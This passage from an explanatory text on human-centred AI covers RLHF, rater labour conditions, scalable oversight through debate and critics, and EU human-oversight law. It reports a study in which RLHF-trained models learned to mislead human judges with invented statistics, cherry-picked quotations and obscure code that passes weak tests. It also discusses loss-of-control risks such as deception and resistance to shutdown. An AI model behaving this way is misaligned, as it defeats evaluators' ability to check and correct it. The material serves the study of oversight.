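Here *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ are the scores of the two answers. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so a rater should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

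In training, the reward model receives a penalty for each comparison, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, in which case the scores shift further. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single scale of quality. If half the raters like short answers and half like long ones, both kinds of answer end up with equal scores, and the model does not learn that there are two groups of raters.

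The reward model also predicts raters' choices imperfectly. In one of OpenAI's tests, it predicted 72 per cent of the choices made by raters whose data it was trained on, and 70 per cent of those made by other raters. A language model trained to maximise the score without limit would learn to write answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a second penalty from the score. This penalty grows as the language model becomes more likely to write an answer than it was after the first step, which keeps the model close to behaviour that people have demonstrated.

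Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But it did no better on tests of social bias, and in most cases it still followed instructions that could lead to harm.

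Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of the assistance game, one in which the person can act only by stating preferences. Russell considers it essential that the machine remains uncertain about a person's preferences and keeps learning about them in use, but RLHF as companies use it omits this. The machine learns a standard of good behaviour before release and then applies it. A chatbot can ask what a user means, but it does not treat the standard as uncertain or revise it by watching her. RLHF also relies on raters who judge answers to other people's requests, and Ouyang and colleagues accepted that these raters may misread what the user intended.

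RLHF is now one stage of training among several. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026) explains that it mainly shapes style and other subtle qualities, while a newer stage rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. AI models also do much of the judging. A comparison by a person costs from about $1 to more than $10, while one by a model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model applies them to choose between answers. Lambert considers people's judgements noisier than models' but less consistently biased, and he reports that companies still see human judgements as a competitive advantage.

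### The raters and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and three quarters were under 35. OpenAI chose the contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. Its instructions asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. Raters put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests.

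Raters agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so on a disputed question the model learned the view of whichever rater received it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, who were paid to work under the researchers' instructions on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that these were the right people.

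Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States, 68 per cent were white and more than 70 per cent had a degree, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). In its reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4, the company says that outside platforms engage and manage the workers.

Whether such differences matter depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers may freely overrule the raters. Under "evidence", raters know something the designers do not, such as whether a medical claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Under "authority", a representative group of people has some right to decide how the system behaves, whether or not the designers agree.

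Each role calls for different raters and different questions. Testing raters for agreement with the company's own answers makes sense if their role is extension, but not if it is authority, because the company may need to hear their disagreement. OpenAI's screening fits extension best, although people often describe RLHF as teaching a model "human values", which suggests evidence or authority. Coyne advises companies to split up the task. A company could then ask doctors whether an answer about heart disease is correct, and ask a cross-section of the public whether a joke is acceptable.

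### Pay and working conditions

Many raters are now doctors, lawyers or people with doctorates. Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors to evaluate answers, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. These figures come from Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), an article about an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada. Scale AI bases pay on the project, the skills it needs and local living costs, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the paper on a set of comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

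Earnings can fall far below the advertised rate. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an Outlier worker in India describes comparing pairs of AI answers for about five hours a day over three days. The worker earned between $20 and $30 but lost their account for an alleged policy breach and was never paid. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. Workers quoted in Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte pour violation des règles* have 20 minutes for a task, and their pay of $20 an hour halves if they take longer. Highly qualified people face similar pressure. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert says that her client sharply cut the time for each task and that she was not paid for tasks that ran over.

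Much of the legal argument concerns whether raters are independent. Scale AI says that its contributors choose when and how much they work. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Scale AI's Outlier platform for two years for the research collective DiPLab, disagrees and says that people work when the platform has tasks for them. More than 900,000 freelancers use Outlier. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries. According to CNA's *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds.

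In the United States, an Outlier worker named Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in December 2024, saying the company had promised $25 an hour and paid a fraction of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) describes this case and a similar one against a competitor. Scale AI and other defendants later agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle McKinney's case while denying they had broken the law. The judge had not ruled on final approval by 17 November 2026, according to Infobae.

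Labour researchers also object to the way AI companies distance themselves from the workers. Silva's investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Fairwork, an academic project that scores employers, has assessed four of these intermediaries, and all scored below 5 out of 10. Two of the four guarantee the minimum wage, and none guarantees a living wage.

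One of Silva's cases shows how little bargaining power the intermediaries themselves have. In 2023, American workers training Google's model for the contractor Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google ended the contract the following year, citing efficiency, and moved the work to other suppliers. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports a larger cut in April 2026, when the outsourcing firm Sama made more than 1,000 people in Nairobi redundant after Meta ended its engagement there. Appen told SOMO that it now pays at least the local minimum wage, and Scale AI called Fairwork's assessment too subjective.

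Conditions are better for some raters. The 19 InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair, but they belonged to a small team that could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Posada (2026) argues more broadly in *Platform Extractivism* that data platforms extract value from people in poorer countries and depend on their poverty to do so. Licklider's remark about workers who were there more to help than to be helped applies to many of these raters. Their treatment matters to human-centred AI for its own sake, and it also affects the models, since a rater who loses money by taking longer has a reason to overlook a subtle mistake.

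### Answers that persuade without being right

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training would teach a model to exploit such mistakes. They measured how well people could judge the work of two small open models before and after RLHF.

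In the reading test, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage, the model's answer and its argument, and earned $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each incorrect one. One version of the model was trained with a reward based on careful human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward based on votes by chatbot users. In the programming test, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. The programming model was rewarded in training when its program passed the two easiest tests, a simple substitute for human approval.

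| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing statistics, picked quotations that suited its answer and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests the students thought of. Nobody had told either model to mislead. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they had not become lazier. When Wen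 and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the fault lay in using approval as the reward.

The models were small even for 2024, and the experiment covered only two kinds of task. Raters with more time might have caught more errors. But short time limits are normal in paid rating work, and developers who check a few answers by hand can be fooled in the same way.

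The result also weakens the off-switch game's assumption that the person's error rate does not depend on how the machine was trained. A machine that has learned to please its judges can make their corrections less reliable, even if it never resists them.

### Critics and debates

Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI work that is too hard or too long for them to check unaided. The simplest is an AI critic, which lists possible faults in an answer for the rater to check. A rater can often confirm a bug in a program much faster than find it. OpenAI's CriticGPT did better than individual people at this kind of review. But in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

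Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. A false answer should have a weak point somewhere, and the opponent has an incentive to find it, so the judge needs to examine only that point. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises their theoretical result that, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class includes problems far too hard for such a judge to solve alone. The theorem is a reason to run experiments, but it doesn't guarantee their results, because real debaters are imperfect and real judges make mistakes.

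The best-known test of debate with human judges came in 2024, from Akbir Khan and colleagues. Two models debated a question about a story that they could read but the judges could not. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help. A more demanding comparison is with "consultancy", in which one model argues for one answer, as an ordinary chatbot does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews Khan's experiment and two others. In these, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human consultants often caused errors by obscuring relevant evidence that an opponent would have pointed out. Jain and colleagues conclude from the earlier research, however, that debate helps only when the debaters have information that the judges lack, as they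 did in Khan's test.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used harder material. It asked people about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge, and controlled for whether they already knew the answers. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it, a real improvement, though they were still wrong more than two times in five. On related topics accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but this difference had no statistical support. Judges who were very confident after the debate were more often right, which would help a company decide which verdicts to trust.

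Weaker AI models in the same experiment did not correct their mistakes as the people did. Other results for AI judges are more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak model sets the training reward after reading a critic's argument about a proposed answer, with no human rater involved. The paper also describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four kinds of game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, draws on 25 interviews with experts to map how people oversee AI systems now and how that oversight could weaken as the systems become more capable.

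### Combining human and machine judgement

Some researchers have borrowed the idea of complementarity from human-computer interaction, Shneiderman's field. It means that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), complementarity requires that the two make different mistakes and that there is some way to exploit the difference.

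Jain and colleagues looked for such a way in fact-checking. They asked people and an AI checker with a search engine whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. The checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time. The 475 people, whom the researchers had not chosen for fact-checking skill, averaged 75.1 per cent, or 80.6 per cent when several people voted on each sentence.

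The checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62 per cent or lower, the checker was right 60.5 per cent of the time, and the people's majority vote 71.3 per cent. When Jain and colleagues used the people's answers for those sentences and the checker's for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent.

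They then gave people the checker's help on the doubtful sentences in ten different forms. When people saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much and repeated its mistakes. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they improved, and overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. Shneiderman had argued for a similar approach in 1997, in which software would show people the data and leave the conclusion to them. As the raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more directive forms of help made their judgements worse. Jain and colleagues conclude that overseeing advanced AI is fundamentally a problem of human-computer interaction, a notable position for an AI safety team.

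Fact-checking may be an unusually favourable case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the approach on a wider range of realistic tasks, using majority votes over 20 answers from GPT-5 mini. Combining these with human judgements improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. The model was wrong and the people right on 8.9 per cent of the items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between the two could have added at most 8.9 points. To raise that limit, people would need to get better at the items the model gets wrong, whether through training, better tools or more time.

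## Human rights and human oversight in AI rules, from 2018

European lawmakers started with the people whose benefit payments or job applications depend on a machine's output, rather than with the raters and fact-checkers whose judgement developers need. In the rights-based form of human-centred AI, those affected are citizens with rights that the organisations building and using the machine have a duty to respect.

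A machine that maximises the satisfaction of preferences can accept a loss to a few people in exchange for a larger gain to many, whereas a right still protects those few. Suppose the welfare agency's scoring system pays 99 claimants in 100 a week sooner and wrongly refuses the other one. Most claimants might well prefer it to the old system, but the one refused can still demand reasons and an appeal. Legislators and courts have already put that right into words, so nobody has to infer it from the claimant's behaviour. But rights are general, and a programmer cannot work out what to build from a right to dignity.

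The EU gave people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions before it had any law specifically about AI. Since May 2018, its General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. If the regulation allows such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Adding a person who approves everything may not be enough to avoid the rule. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

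### The expert group and its footnote

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. Its 52 members came from 28 countries and included academics, company staff, trade unionists and consumer advocates. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the view of the group's coordinator. The members had nine months to write the guidelines and worked by consensus.

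The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (18 December 2018) derived design requirements from rights. It argued that human dignity implies that people should be free to make choices about their own lives. They can do so only if they know enough to give or refuse consent, so developers have to provide the information they need. The draft called this approach "human-centric", which it defined as making human values the primary consideration and human well-being the goal.

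A passage on "potential longer-term concerns" came from the other agenda. Its examples were artificial consciousness, machines that form moral judgements and act on them, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. AGI means a machine that can learn any intellectual task a person can. The draft conceded that such developments were speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but argued that the possible harm was great enough to justify research. A footnote warned that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if designers had built them in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that later versions kept the same goals. A notice above the passage said it was highly controversial within the group and asked readers for their views.

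One member of the group, Jaan Tallinn, had been funding work on these risks for years. He was a founding engineer of Skype and a director of DeepMind, and he co-founded both Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, according to *Jaan Tallinn* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk names two of its researchers, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, as advisers to the group.

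In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Avin and Belfield concentrated on security and deliberate misuse. They recommended mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, teams of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, security features in AI chips, and protection for whistleblowers. They also criticised stories of a "robot apocalypse", and most of their advice did not depend on concern about superintelligence.

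More than 500 people commented on the draft, and they were as divided about AGI as the group was. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, reports that the ethicists Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. Smuha names nobody but writes that the argument lasted until the final hour of the final meeting. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they disagreed about whether those risks included AGI and artificial moral agents.

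The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, kept a short paragraph calling for regular assessment of long-term concerns because their impact could be high, although Klöver and Fanta write that the long-term section had vanished. The group moved the examples into a footnote, which lists AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI" as examples that some people consider long-term concerns and many others believe to be unrealistic. The group removed the draft's warning about self-improvement and value alignment.

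Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had argued for the longer passage, protested in the press. The extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* include his complaint that the guidelines ignore long-term risks. Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he was also disappointed.

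Metzinger's other grievance concerned more immediate harms. He and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were responsible for drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their candidates included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members pressed to remove the term "red lines", according to Klöver and Fanta, who count 26 company and lobby representatives in the group and only four experts in ethics.

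Metzinger's conclusion that no non-negotiable principles remained overstates the change. The final text describes some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and says that a system should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable compromise can be found. But the red lines were meant to identify applications that companies must never build, and the final text identifies none.

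Smuha reports that the divisions over AGI often did not follow the members' professions or employers, and the reported threats to leave came from ethicists. Both points count against treating the two disputes as a single victory for industry. In the end all 52 members signed and none wrote a dissent, although the first page notes that they did not all agree with every statement. Metzinger himself called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document on the subject in the world.

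He also rejected its central term, arguing that only people can be trustworthy. The guidelines, however, apply the term to the whole sociotechnical system, including the people who develop and use the machine.

### Seven requirements and three modes of oversight

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the seven requirements in the final document:

1. human agency and oversight
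2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

The December draft had ten requirements, with robustness and safety listed separately. Avin and Belfield had urged the group to keep the two separate, comparing AI to a bridge that has to withstand attack and also be safe for its users. The final version merged them. It also moved human oversight, which the draft had placed under "Governance of AI Autonomy", into the first requirement.

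The guidelines distinguish three forms of oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the group thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors it once it is running. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic and social effects, and decides when to use it, how much discretion to leave to staff, and whether to use it at all.

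In the welfare office, a caseworker who reads every file before a payment stops is in the loop. A supervisor who watches the refusal rates and can pause the scoring is on the loop. The head of the agency is in command if she can decide that disability claims are unsuitable for scoring. The caseworker may spot a misread document, and the supervisor may spot that the system refuses twice as many claims in one district as in another, but each may miss what the other notices. Neither can usually question whether the agency should have bought the system.

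The guidelines were voluntary, and the Commission presented them partly as industrial policy. Its vice-president, Andrus Ansip, hoped that leadership in "human-centric AI that people can trust" would give Europe a competitive advantage, according to *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019). The Commission endorsed the seven requirements the same day in its policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). From June to December 2019, organisations tested a list of questions for checking their own systems, and the group published a revised list in 2020.

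*Laying down the law on AI*, which group member Fanny Hidvegi co-wrote for the digital rights organisation Access Now, argued that the guidelines could only be a first step, because companies might write off a breach of ethics as collateral damage, while human rights have established standards and institutions to enforce them. Hidvegi and her co-author thought turning the guidelines into law would be fairly straightforward, since the principles came from rights that already bound the EU. In June 2019 the expert group recommended considering binding duties for systems with a significant effect on people's lives, including records of how a system reached its results and oversight before it goes into use.

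### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. One of the purposes listed in its opening article is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and its preamble repeats the expert group's seven requirements. The Act bans some AI systems, and its strictest rules for the rest apply to those it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI in products such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment, policing, and decisions about public benefits. The welfare agency's system would almost certainly be classed as high-risk.

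Article 14 sets out human oversight for these systems. It distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops the system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

| Provision | Requirement | Example in the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The design lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | The screen shows a score in time for someone to question it |
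| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | It covers a manager who treats a high error score as proof of fraud |
| 14(3) | Measures match the system's risks, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer to carry out | The supplier builds an override, and the agency decides who may use it |
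| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice faults | Caseworkers know that scores are unreliable for self-employed people |
| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny | Training includes cases in which the score was wrong |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | Nobody reads a score of 80 as an 80 per cent chance of fraud |
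| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A caseworker pays a claim that the system flagged |
| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Scoring stops and claims go to staff |
| 14(5) | At least two competent people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it | None, because the system identifies nobody |

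The powers in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to decide how much control is enough. Most of Article 14 requires a person who could step in, which corresponds to being on the loop or in command. Only 14(5) makes human approval a condition of each decision, and EU or national law can waive its two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

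Article 14 mainly concerns design. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses situations where a caseworker is formally allowed to overrule a score but a manager discourages it. However, the Act does not limit how many files one person may handle, and knowing about automation bias does not necessarily protect people from it. Experiments are needed to determine whether this kind of oversight catches mistakes.

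The Act requires the agency to tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A claimant who receives a serious adverse decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role. These provisions help with errors that the caseworker misses, if claimants have the time and knowledge to complain.

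Several of Metzinger's red lines also returned as law. The Act bans social scoring that harms people unjustifiably or in settings unrelated to where the data came from. It also bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person. People must generally be told when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act does not cover military systems, so it does not ban autonomous weapons.

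The bans have applied since February 2025, but Article 14 takes effect later. Under the original text, it would have applied to the listed purposes from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates. In 2026, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed that the article would apply to the listed purposes, including public benefits, from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A company that breaches these duties will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

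### A treaty and other governments' versions

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, took longer to agree on a text but sought a wider membership for it. Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, notes that the Council's foreign ministers agreed on 17 May 2019 to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. The Council adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024.

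The convention binds governments, which must make rules for others. Governments must ensure adequate transparency and oversight, give people enough information to contest decisions that significantly affect their rights, and provide a way to complain. They must also consider whether to ban some uses or place a moratorium on them. The convention has no equivalent of Article 14's list of powers, so each country decides what adequate oversight requires. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a government may apply the convention or choose different measures that achieve the same purpose. Activities that protect national security are exempt.

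The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. To enter into force, it needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025 it did not yet have enough ratifications.

Other governments used similar language with less legal backing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019 that included "human-centred values and fairness". Smuha points out that several experts served on both the EU's and the OECD's expert groups and that the Commission took part in the OECD's work, which helps explain why the principles resemble the EU's guidelines. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut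 down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in unwanted ways.

Japan's government published its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. The principles rule out uses of AI that infringe constitutional rights, but they are also part of a plan to reorganise the economy around data and automation, and much of the document covers education and innovation. In this version of human-centred AI, people need protection from AI, but they should also learn enough to use it well and avoid depending on it too much.

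China's government prefers the term "people-centred". Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 makes human well-being the goal, provided that AI keeps society secure and respects people's rights and interests. Ethical norms that a Chinese government committee issued in 2021 are close to Article 14. Under these norms, people should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction and stop a system at any time, and AI should always remain under human control. Like the OECD's and Japan's principles, the norms do not give individuals a right to sue. This matters most when the state runs the system. Metzinger thought China's mass surveillance disqualified the country from serious debate on AI ethics.

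Agreement on the wording of AI principles is weak evidence of agreement on anything else. In June 2019 the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds an emerging consensus on principles such as fairness and human oversight, but says they remain difficult to put into daily practice, especially in regulated fields such as healthcare and law.

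### Loss of control in EU law

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is used for. That approach did not suit general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, because the same model can draft a letter or write software for an attack. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models. Parliament and the Council added such rules in negotiations that continued after ChatGPT's release.

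The additions brought the concerns of human-compatible AI into the Act. The Act classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Recital 110, a paragraph of the preamble, describes these risks, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also names discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. A recital creates no duty by itself, but it guides courts and officials in reading the articles, including Article 55, which requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

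The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can do this. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible sources include deception, self-improvement, the pursuit of power and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Bostrom had given reasons to expect several of these in a machine with a fixed objective, and the expert group's final guidelines left out the warning about self-improvement.

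For each risk, a signatory must test the model, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and withhold the model or add safeguards if the risk exceeds that level. It must report the results to the Commission's AI Office and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

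The two parts of the Act treat the shutdown problem differently. Under Article 14, a stop button is something engineers can fit and staff can learn to press. The code also covers the risk that the model itself might deceive the people who would press it, or resist their corrections. If the welfare agency's scoring system ran on a general-purpose model, both sets of rules would apply. The model's developer would have to test for loss of control, while the system's provider and the agency would have to ensure that caseworkers could overrule a score. Even if the model passed every test for obedience, caseworkers might not have time to check its scores.

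Human rights groups had reason to complain about the code's priorities. Its first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination alongside loss of control. In the final version, discrimination is no longer one of the four compulsory risks, and signatories have to consider threats to fundamental rights only when they look for further risks. The high-risk rules already cover discrimination in hiring, credit and benefits, which supporters could cite in defence of the shorter list. That defence is weaker because most of those rules have been postponed until December 2027, whereas the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025.

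The Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models in August 2026. Its officials had already arranged for experts to help them watch for signs that companies were losing control of their own AI, according to The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026).

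## Designing AI as a tool under human control, from 2019

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee, override and stop, but it leaves the design details to the providers. One form of human-centred AI, from researchers in human-computer interaction, is largely about these details. The researchers start from a person doing a job and ask how much a machine can do automatically while that person stays in charge of the result.

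### Stanford's institute

Stanford University launched its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) on 18 March 2019, three weeks before the EU's expert group published its guidelines. Its first directors were Fei-Fei Li, a former head of the university's AI laboratory, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost. Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019) traces the institute to a conversation in Li's driveway in 2016. Li was worried that nearly everyone building AI came from mathematics, computer science or engineering, that very few were women, and that too few were philosophers, historians or behavioural scientists.

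The founders adopted three principles. The institute would study and forecast AI's effects on people and guide its development accordingly. Applications should augment human abilities rather than replace people. Researchers should also develop intelligence as subtle as a human's, which is in tension with the second principle because a machine with humanlike intelligence could take over a person's job. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his book of that name, Shneiderman (2022) treats imitating human behaviour as legitimate science and building useful applications as legitimate engineering, but thinks designers go wrong when they assume that a useful machine should resemble a person.

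The institute launched with 200 participating academics from all seven of the university's schools and was already supporting about 55 research teams, according to Adams in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. The teams' projects included work on refugee resettlement and the running of intensive care units. Most members of the advisory council came from technology companies and investment firms, whereas Mike Cooley had consulted shop-floor workers at Lucas Aerospace. Stuart Russell was among the first distinguished fellows, which also linked the institute to human-compatible AI.

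In May 2026 the university announced that it was merging the institute with its data science initiative and keeping the HAI name. Stanford University (2026) reported that the institute's own network had more than 400 scholars. The institute's director is James Landay, a specialist in human-computer interaction.

### The 1978 scale

Stanford's principles favour augmentation but do not specify how to divide a task between a person and a machine. For decades, engineers had thought about this using a scale of ten levels of automation from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table below applies the levels to a benefit claim.

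| Level | What the computer does | Example with a benefit claim |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A caseworker reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen shows "pay", "refuse" and "ask for documents" |
| 3 | Reduces the list to a few | The screen no longer shows "refuse" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends asking for a payslip |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It sends the request when the caseworker clicks |
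| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It sends the request at 5 pm unless she cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the request and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | She can look the request up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | It notifies her only of claims it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | She has no part in the case |

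Up to level 6, the caseworker can prevent the action. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work, and the levels differ only in what she finds out. The agency could move from level 9 to level 7 by switching on notifications, without automating any less. The scale therefore combines how much work a machine does with how much a person knows and can change.

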